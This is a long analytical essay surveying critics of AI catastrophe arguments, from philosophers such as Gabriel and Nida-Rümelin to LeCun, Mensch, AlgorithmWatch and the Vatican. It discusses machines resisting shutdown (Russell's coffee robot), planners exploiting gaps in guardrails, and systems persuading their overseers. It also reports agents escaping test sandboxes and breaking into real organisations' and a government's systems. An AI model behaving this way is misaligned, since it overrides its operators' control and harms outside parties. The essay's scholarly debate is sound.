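Gabriel's early view of AI comes from *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018), whose title means both the sense and the point of thinking. He takes the first meaning literally, arguing that thinking is a sense, like sight or hearing, through which an animal is in touch with reality. Only organisms have senses, and a computer is not an organism. It contains a model of thinking, which people made from the traces their own thinking leaves behind. Like a map of the Alps, which is not steep, a model need not share the properties of what it represents.

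Gabriel's *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI*, an essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation that cites works as recent as 2022, defines intelligence as the ability to solve a given problem in a finite time. It counts one system as more intelligent than another if it solves the same problem faster. By that measure, machines beat people at chess and Go. But living beings solve problems in order to survive, and nothing inside an AI system is directed at keeping the system going. AI systems do not, "so far at least", build the chips and power stations they depend on. Without its users, an AI system is just a computer in which certain processes occur. Gabriel concludes that machine intelligence is real but depends on its human setting.

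The qualifier "so far at least" is a large concession, because it turns a claim about the nature of machines into one about the present state of industry. Something dependent can also be dangerous. A virus cannot reproduce without a host and has no interest in anything, but it can still kill the host. Gabriel's definition also weakens his argument. If intelligence is measured by speed at solving problems, a machine that solved almost every problem faster than people would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, whether or not its intelligence was borrowed.

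The distinction between a model and the real thing matters less when the product of thinking is a move, a text or a piece of code, because an imitation can produce the same thing. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated chess player wins real games, and a simulated programmer writes programs that run. Gabriel may still be right that nobody is thinking inside the machine, but the catastrophe argument is about what the machine does.

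Gabriel deals with Bostrom in a footnote, where he says that Bostrom goes wrong in a "paradigmatic" way by describing futuristic systems and ignoring the reality of AI, which already raises ethical problems. The objection is to Bostrom's choice of subject and does not address the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

Gabriel's main objection in the essay is moral. He calls it mistaken and dangerous to think that people could build machines whose moral judgements are better than their own. In his view, moral thinking belongs to vulnerable, mortal beings who can feel with one another. He grants that machines might judge more consistently than people, but says that this consistency would block moral progress, which means seeing something that the old rules missed. He concludes that people must avoid "under all circumstances" handing their ethics over to non-human agents.

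### Gabriel's change of mind

Gabriel no longer believes this. He showed an early sign of changing his mind at a conference in 2024. According to DLD's *The New Ethics of AI*, he still doubted that AI was intelligent in the way people are, but he proposed building a system to study and improve human moral thinking.

Gabriel (2026) broke with his earlier position in an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, which the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed in January 2026. He writes that philosophers who keep naming limits that AI will supposedly never cross sound like people uttering "desperate incantations" against something that nobody can now stop. His own 2018 book belonged to that tradition. He reasons that people use language to express what they feel as well as to pass on information, and that they also express things they have not noticed about themselves, so a system trained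 on vast amounts of language learns patterns of feeling as well as patterns of words. Gabriel now says that AI "knows" people better than all psychotherapists, pastors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together. He keeps a little of his earlier caution by putting "knows" in inverted commas and by saying that AI has no share in touch, glances and bodily feeling, and can only simulate them.

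Gabriel used to say that machines would block moral progress, but he now wants companies to build machines that drive it. In July 2026 Lüber reported that he prefers an "ethics with AI" to an "ethics of AI". Bos, in *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“*, reported on a discussion at the 2026 philosophy festival phil.cologne under a headline that called Kant an imbecile and said Gabriel wanted to leave moral questions to AI. The headline may exaggerate, but Frank, in *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, also presents him as arguing that AI can improve people's moral judgement, while still discussing where the technology should stop.

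Gabriel still disagrees with Bostrom. In the newspaper extract, he says the fundamental problem of AI lies deeper than disinformation, breaches of privacy or rigged elections. He says that people are no longer alone inside their own souls and have to learn to live with that. In a debate with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann, Gabriel was asked whether AI would bring a golden age or the slow displacement of humanity. He answered, "It's entirely in our hands," according to Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know*, and added that everything depends on which systems people build and who builds them.

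That answer is harder to defend now than it would have been in 2018. If machines only modelled thought and depended on people for everything, it would be natural to say that people controlled the machines' future. But Gabriel has since come to believe that machines see through people better than people see through themselves, and a system with that ability would be well placed to persuade the people supposed to oversee it. He still dismisses the catastrophe argument, although he has given up a premise that made it easy to dismiss.

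His new position is unusual among German critics, though he is not quite alone. Schubert, in *Kritische Theorie und KI*, complains that philosophers and sociologists long treated the subject with condescension, saying, for example, that even insects and octopuses were more intelligent than AI. The philosopher and biographer Rüdiger Safranski defends the older view. *Rüdiger Safranski erklärt, wie wir die KI vermenschlichen* (Schütt, August 2026) presents his argument that people who humanise AI devalue themselves.

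### Digital humanism and acting for reasons

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former minister of state for culture, and Nathalie Weidenfeld, a writer and film scholar, published *Digitaler Humanismus* in 2018. They argue against treating machines as persons or people as machines. Digital humanism is now also the name of a wider movement that regards machines as tools without minds and leaves responsibility with people. Computer scientists in Vienna issued a manifesto under the same name in 2019, and Nida-Rümelin later helped write the German Ethics Council's opinion on AI.

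Its central argument is that only a being that acts for reasons can be responsible. A person who acts responsibly can state the reasons for and against an action, weigh them, and do what the better reasons support. Reasons are normative, meaning they concern what someone ought to believe or do. An algorithm is a fixed set of steps from an input to an output, and each step follows whether or not there is a reason for it. A computer can therefore imitate the weighing of reasons without weighing any, so responsibility stays with the people who design, sell and use the machine.

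A scene in *I, Robot* (2004), one of the films the book draws on, shows the difference. Two cars are sinking in a river, and a robot can rescue only one person. It calculates that a detective has a 45% chance of survival and a girl an 11% chance, so it saves the detective, who is shouting at it to save the girl. He later says that a human being would have known that 11% was enough. A programmer could give children extra weight in the calculation. The digital humanist replies that people do not start with a complete set of weights, and often discover what matters to them while they deliberate.

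Nida-Rümelin supports this with a result from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is valid. Nida-Rümelin argues that if even logic has no general algorithm, the far messier reasoning of everyday life cannot have one.

Church's theorem is correct, but it does not separate people from machines. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of every valid formula. It fails only on some invalid ones, where it may search forever without establishing that no proof exists. Human logicians have no method that decides every case either, though they try different approaches and sometimes succeed. To get from Church's theorem to a human advantage, Nida-Rümelin would have to show that people can reliably settle cases that no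 program can, which the theorem does not establish.

This objection does not affect the claim about responsibility, which does not depend on how well machines perform. Courts cannot punish a program, and a company that blames its software for a death is evading the question. But a machine that is responsible for nothing can still do things its operators cannot stop. Digital humanism arguably gives people an extra reason to fear that outcome, since they would be responsible for a machine they could no longer correct. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld come close to this point when they warn against taking robots for persons, since anyone who did so would owe the robot rights and could no longer simply switch it off.

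### Laurence Devillers and "major risks"

Laurence Devillers, a professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University, studies machines that detect and imitate emotion. She shares the view that such machines feel nothing. She worries that people respond to a friendly voice even when they know nobody is behind it, and that whoever owns the voice can exploit this. In an early experiment at a primary school, she and her colleagues found that a robot and a smart speaker swayed children's choices more than an adult did. She has written mostly about the dangers of manipulation and emotional dependence, which don't require a machine to have a mind or a goal of its own.

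On 4 December 2026 the French parliamentary channel Public Sénat released an interview with her under a more dramatic title, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026). It quotes her as warning that without guardrails "we are heading for major risks". In his introduction, Jourdin asks whether AI could escape its creators, whether machines will be more intelligent than people, and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates. The introduction does not specify which of these, if any, she means by major risks, and it mentions neither extinction nor a takeover.

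The title is weak evidence that Devillers has changed her position. "Major risks" could refer to mass manipulation, which she has worked on for years, as easily as to loss of control, and guardrails are a remedy for both. Still, this French specialist once spent much of her time calming fears of robots and now appears in public mainly to warn about AI.

### Yann LeCun and machines that do not want to rule

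LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded his own company, AMI Labs. At first he sounds like one of the philosophers. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A month earlier he had told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence (Knees and Holtermann, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026).

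But LeCun expects a different kind of machine to surpass people eventually, and he has raised 890 million euros to work on it. He denies that such machines would then want to take over. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because evolution gave humans both. Humans' ancestors lived in groups and competed for rank. Machines have no such ancestors, so there is no reason to expect them to have the drive unless someone builds it in. LeCun often adds that orangutans are very clever, live mostly alone and show no wish to dominate others.

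Ganascia, Nida-Rümelin and the early Gabriel reject the first step of the catastrophe argument, that machines could surpass people, at least if surpassing people involves thinking. LeCun accepts that step but rejects the third, that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. The two objections do not reinforce each other. AMI Labs is attempting something impossible if the philosophers are right that machines cannot match human thought. But if LeCun is right, their argument offers no reassurance, and safety depends entirely on how engineers design the machines' goals.

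Russell answered LeCun and Zador in a public Facebook exchange that year. He argued that a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. This directly counters the argument from evolution, which shows only that machines will not inherit ambition from ancestors. LeCun replied that the robot's reason disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

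The safeguards are the real substance of his position. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his case for "objective-driven" systems with built-in guardrails. In the design that LeCun has been describing since 2022, the system has a world model, which predicts the state of its surroundings after each possible action. For every plan it considers, it adds up a cost:

total cost = distance from the goal at the end + penalties for every predicted state that breaks a guardrail

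It then carries out the plan that scores best. A kitchen robot holding a knife would reject any plan in which its arm swings near a person, because the penalty outweighs the gain. A language model has no step for rejecting plans, since it produces one word after another. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, LeCun concedes that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, because its training covers only a tiny part of what users might type. He blames this on the architecture, not on intelligence as such.

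LeCun's design is a serious proposal, and it would be an improvement if it worked. For it to work, the world model has to predict the harm, and someone has to have written a guardrail that covers it. LeCun wants the model to leave out details that it cannot predict, which makes planning feasible, but a guardrail cannot penalise what the model has left out. Writing the guardrails also poses the problem that Russell raised about objectives in general. A planner that searches for the plan with the lowest penalty will also find plans that score well only because whoever wrote the rules forgot something. LeCun regards this as ordinary engineering, to be solved by trial and correction, and compares AI with aircraft. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and that method does not help with an accident that nobody can reverse.

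LeCun became blunter in autumn 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him for *Fortune* on 1 October. According to Constantin's (2026) report on that interview, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed recent incidents with "rogue" AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their systems. A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why it acted as it did afterward.

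LeCun made his latest detailed statement on 12 October at a press event in Seoul, which the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing down development. He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear because progress is gradual and spread over many fields. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

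Gradual progress rules out a surprise, but the catastrophe argument does not depend on one. The comparison with jets holds only where the standards exist, and today's language models are not the kind of system that LeCun says can be safe by design. He told the same audience that fine-tuning can keep them from giving dangerous answers, which is a much weaker assurance. He also said that AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters more than he seemed to allow, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software development. A machine would need those skills most to design its own successor, as in Irving John Good's argument.

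## The charge that talk of extinction serves the companies and hides present harms

While LeCun and the philosophers argue about what machines can become, other critics ask what the people giving the warnings stand to gain. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia did both in his book on the singularity, which compares the big technology companies to firefighters who start fires, because they warn of a danger they are creating.

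Critics who make this charge usually treat three claims as one. They say that the warnings advertise the companies' products, steer regulation towards rules that suit large firms, and draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Each claim could be true without the others. A warning might sell a product without influencing any law, and a sincere warning from someone with nothing to sell might still distract people from other problems.

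### Fear as advertising

The Italian philosopher Luca Taddio put the advertising claim carefully in the newspaper Il Riformista on 15 September 2026. *Così l'AI ci salverà dall'Apocalisse che ci ha appena annunciato* (Taddio, 2026) starts with earlier fears, including the atomic bomb, the hole in the ozone layer, Covid and climate change, and accepts that each had a real cause. Taddio is interested in how easily a risk becomes the announcement of a catastrophe. If a carmaker said its new model might become uncontrollable, nobody would take this for an advertisement. In the AI market, he argues, a company that calls its system extremely dangerous is also calling it extremely powerful. He credits Luciano Floridi with seeing this clearly.

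The British writer Richard Seymour made a similar case in the magazine Jacobin, and Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarised it for Italian readers. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", coined by the American scholar Lee Vinsel, for criticism that inflates the importance of what it criticises. He adds that companies use the warnings to justify the race to build stronger models, saying that if the careful ones slowed down, the careless ones would take the lead. This argument is better than the one about advertising because it holds even if everyone is sincere. A laboratory head who truly fears a rival's AI has the same reason to hurry as one who only wants the money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes much the same complaint about "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

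In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the warnings brought in money and found none. Most of them are philosophers at Belgian universities, and one, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they attribute both to ChatGPT, which excited investors and worried other people.

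The case of the French company Mistral supports their explanation. According to Fortune (2024), it raised $113 million a month after its launch, when it had no product and had barely started hiring. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has never promoted AI as a threat to humanity, and has called the fascination with machines that outsmart people "very religious". Investors evidently fund companies that promise powerful AI whether or not those companies warn of its dangers.

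Some warnings are also hard to explain as advertising. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. In the same month a researcher left Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Cancelling a release costs a company money, and people who resign have little reason to promote their former employer. The advertising claim is plausible for some statements by chief executives, but it cannot explain why so many academics signed the extinction statement.

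Taddio's ozone example also shows that a company can profit from a warning that is true. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, disputed the science for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

### A critic with a product of his own

Mensch is the best-known European businessman to make the charge. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings, he called them "mostly distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the real risk in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that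 the tools for exerting it belonged to the people talking about extreme risks.

He has an obvious interest in saying so, because if ChatGPT is a tool of political influence in American hands, European customers have a reason to buy from Mistral. Fortune reports that he had already told the New York Times that it was unsafe to let American competitors set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe needed a "champion" like his company. By Taddio's reasoning, this warning also advertises AI, because a machine that can change how a country votes is a very powerful product.

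By September Mensch's argument had changed. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", Constantin reports. By then Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of real organisations. Mensch said that companies need ways to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Mistral provides its business customers with systems for monitoring agents.

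The two statements are hard to reconcile. In February Mensch treated the extreme risks as science fiction that served to distract people. But a risk must be real for anyone to be negligent about it, and an agent that does something nobody expected is at least mildly misaligned. Mistral still had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models, and Mensch expected the next one to close much of the gap with the American laboratories.

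Mensch has a stake in this argument, as Altman and Amodei do, which is a reason to check what he says. His worry about elections holds up without relying on his word, because a few companies do supply the assistants that many people consult. His claim about his competitors' motives is harder to check, and he is not a reliable source on them.

Some supporters of faster AI development also question the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. European campaigners who make the same accusation want stricter rules, so people can agree about the companies' motives and still disagree about policy.

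### Tafani and Mühlhoff on ideology

Daniela Tafani, a political philosopher at the University of Pisa, objects to how AI is described even when no one mentions extinction. In *Intelligenza artificiale e impostura*, Tafani (2023) argues that describing machine-learning systems as intelligent, immaterial and humanlike hides the exploitation behind them and protects the business models of large "intellectual monopolies". She is nearly as critical of AI ethics because, in her view, talk of fair algorithms offers a myth in place of the political decision people need about whether to let automated statistics govern a part of their lives at all.

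In the slides *Etica dell’intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, Tafani (2023) names two fallacies: assuming that AI systems work, and arguing from examples that belong to the future or to science fiction. In *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell’intelligenza artificiale*, Tafani (2024) uses the vocabulary of AI safety to criticize the industry. She writes that the political problem is the misalignment between the interests of the technology monopolies and the public interest, not how to align a technological mind with human values.

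The warning against assuming that AI works is still good advice when a company offers to predict who will commit a crime or fail at a job. It is less useful for agents. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission in September 2026, the problem was that it was capable of doing so. Tafani's concern about misalignment between companies and the public is also compatible with concern about technical misalignment. A company whose interests conflict with the public's is more likely to release a system it cannot control, so anyone who accepts her analysis has an extra reason to take the catastrophe argument seriously.

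Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at the University of Osnabrück, takes the political criticism further in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism", 2025). He connects the expectation of superintelligence, along with transhumanism and longtermism, to the authoritarian politics of part of Silicon Valley. People who believe an all-powerful machine is coming may think elections and courts matter less than who builds it. This is a serious reason to watch what powerful people do with the belief. But the belief alone does not determine a person's politics, since it also leads some people to call for strict public control of the companies.

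### Who wants which rules

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated decisions affect people, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies exaggerate a future danger. This makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to control what they have made. He contrasts this with the response of several American cigarette companies, whose heads met in December 1953 to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful and decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

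Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that because tobacco and energy executives played down risks, the theory that AI executives gain by exaggerating them needs good evidence.

Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mostly from 2023. Elon Musk and other executives signed the pause letter in March, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused. In September von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that the companies noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

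This shows that a speaker could raise both extinction and voluntary rules in the same speech, but not that one led to the other. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it along with hundreds of others but did not publish it. The Members of the European Parliament who answered the pause letter promised additional rules, so the letter did not distract them from regulating.

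Other narratives were competing for politicians' attention. Ifri (2024), a French think tank, lists the risk of extinction, the race for power and the fear of falling behind among the narratives that steer AI's development and regulation. Researchers in Karlsruhe who reviewed 81 papers agree that the catastrophe narrative is already shaping policy. But a government that softens its rules for fear of losing to America or China is acting on a different narrative, which Mensch's talk of a European champion encourages.

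Mensch also makes a more specific claim about regulation. PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation* summarises his view that the American companies want regulation so that nobody can catch up with them. As in other industries, a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for smaller companies. If every developer had to pay €5 million a year for safety audits, the cost would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning €50 billion and 5% for one earning €100 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

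Whether this happens depends on how the rule is written. A law that applies only to the most expensive models spares small companies. California's Senate Bill 1047, for example, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The state could sue if a developer broke the rules and its model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if large companies talked about catastrophe in order to get rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, and Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

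OpenAI had behaved in much the same way in Europe. The Nation asks why Altman, if AI is so dangerous, threatened to pull the company out of the European Union when the EU moved ahead with regulation. He withdrew the threat within days. The magazine adds that he was proposing, in the same period, a system that would let only firms with enough money for safety research develop AI. Mistral, which does not believe in the danger, also lobbied against binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT, and the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position in a November 2023 paper.

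The companies' opposition is therefore evidence against the idea that they wanted binding safety rules as a barrier to competitors. It fits the simpler explanation that companies support regulation while it is distant or voluntary and resist it once a drafted text would bind them. This somewhat damages their credibility, but not that of researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported the Californian bill.

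### AlgorithmWatch on longtermism and money

The distraction claim doesn't depend on the companies' motives. The most developed European case for it is AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a way of setting priorities that they find in longtermism and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good.

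They mainly object to a calculation of expected lives saved. Suppose a new hospital would certainly save 10,000 lives, and 1,000 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save a million lives on average, a hundred times as many as the hospital. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, but almost any figure favors the project because the number of future people is so large. Loi and colleagues conclude that dialogue between the two sides cannot work on these terms, since one framework is "designed to override the other". Human rights count for little in such a calculation because there is no obvious way to put a number on a violated right.

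This is a sound criticism of anyone who sets priorities in that way, but it does not apply to people who fear a catastrophe within their lifetime. An AI takeover in 2045 would kill or subjugate people who are alive now, so someone who gives no weight to future generations could still consider it the most urgent problem.

Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for business, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. But this leaves out the cost of precautions, which companies have to pay before anyone knows whether AI will stay controllable. OpenAI, for example, gave up the income from GPT-6.1 Astra while AI was still controllable.

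They are more persuasive when they describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until society can no longer coordinate to deal with threats. They consider this as plausible as misalignment and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. It resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If they are right, work on accountability also helps prevent catastrophe, and the two sides have less reason to compete than they suggest.

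### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects.

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
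4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on possible future systems.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if they are true.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find that executives are prominent, but attribute this to their wealth and power, as in other industries. Companies do respond to present harms when their brand is at stake. Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians Newsom and Biden dealt with present harms too. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one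 on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also rejects the assumption that attention is fixed, since worry about one danger of AI can make people curious about others. It judges the argument "largely unsupported", but concedes that there may be some distraction and some real trade-offs, since cleaning racist text out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

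Their examples are good, but nearly all are American. They also rely heavily on a 2023 online review whose writer disclosed working closer to the AI safety side and called each strand of the evidence weak. Their reconstruction makes the argument look more fragile than it is, because a critic doesn't need all four effects. The charge of distraction would hold even if politicians alone were neglecting present harms because of talk about extinction.

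The *Nature* editorial that did most to spread the argument has a different weakness. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes its contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "actual risks". Calling only the present harms "actual" assumes that the risk of extinction isn't real, which is the point in dispute.

### What readers of alarming headlines think

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

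Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

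The alarming headlines slightly raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table gives the results for those ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The p-values here are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

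| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

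Six of the seven changes run against the distraction claim, though only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten. That result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third study did not find the same drop. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it could have missed a small drop but probably not one of that size.

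In every group, participants in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a compatible result by testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talking about extinction is a poor way for a company to hold the public's attention.

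The experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. The ratings also let people give every danger a high score. A parliament has limited days and a ministry has a limited budget, so distraction could occur there even if no voter was ever distracted. The article's title claims more than this evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

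### Lawmakers and budgets

There is less evidence about lawmakers, and it is mixed. The British government devoted most of its 2023 AI Safety Summit to extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing it with that of climate summits, which also leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. In Brussels, von der Leyen gave a speech on extinction, but the AI Act does not mention human extinction. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank that regards longtermism as a flawed philosophy, noted this omission with relief.

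Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given to AI safety research. They call this movement's resources "outsized", but give no matching figure for work on present harms. Ten other American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work in November 2023, after the extinction statement. *Whose Safety?* found that AI safety has also overtaken AI ethics in published research. This would be expected if talk of extinction drew support away from work on present harms, but also if new donors had paid for new researchers without taking anything from other work. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor Swoboda and colleagues have established whether funders who began to pay for AI safety cut their spending on discrimination or working conditions, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

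## Paolo Benanti, the Vatican and Catholic ethics of technology

The Catholic Church shares many of AlgorithmWatch's concerns about present harms and, like Floridi, holds in its documents that machines do not think. But the Vatican has not used either point to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Paolo Benanti, the Italian friar most closely associated with its work on AI, wants governments to forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that people can build it safely. He also believes that handing certain decisions to machines is wrong even if the results are good.

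Benanti belongs to the Third Order Regular of St Francis and teaches moral philosophy at LUISS University in Rome. *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025) describes him as an adviser to Pope Francis and to Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025. Benanti plays down this role in Roland Berger's *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, calling himself a consultant to the Vatican rather than someone who whispers in the Pope's ear. He also chairs an Italian government commission on AI and information, and once sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. None of these posts lets him speak for the Church, so his articles and the statements he signs represent only his own views.

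### Algorethics

Benanti's programme, which he calls "algorethics", means building moral limits into a system so that its choices remain open to human judgement. He wants engineers to give machines a kind of doubt as well as numerical targets, so that a machine stops and refers the decision to a person when it cannot determine whether an action would respect the people it affects.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to allocate intensive care beds. An ordinary version might rank patients by their chance of survival and assign the beds. An algorethical version would show doctors the ranking and the reasons for it, flag patients unlike those in its data, and leave the choice to the doctors.

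Benanti's proposal resembles Stuart Russell's for machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Russell values this uncertainty because it gives a machine an incentive to accept being switched off. Benanti's reason is that the decision belongs to a person. Both proposals fail when a badly trained machine assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, because it then doesn't ask for help. The human check can also become a formality if a tired doctor approves every recommendation.

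### The Rome Call and the G7

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Call uses "algorethics" more broadly, to mean the ethical use of AI under six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed at the launch, and Cisco joined in 2024. That July, leaders from 11 religions signed it in Hiroshima, according to the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI*. Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI there, according to the American bishops' conference article *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*.

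None of the six principles addresses AI systems that resist correction, and the Call has no means of enforcement. Daniela Tafani's complaint that AI ethics replaces political decisions is somewhat persuasive here, since Microsoft could sign the Call without giving up any product.

Francis raised the subject with heads of government on 14 June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He gave the example of programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. Such a program estimates the chance that the prisoner will commit another crime from data such as the type of offence and the prisoner's conduct. Francis objected that a machine cannot take into account that people keep developing and can surprise everyone. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among options, while human beings can also decide "in their hearts". He told the leaders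 that human dignity depends on people keeping proper control over the choices AI programs make.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and the survival of humanity

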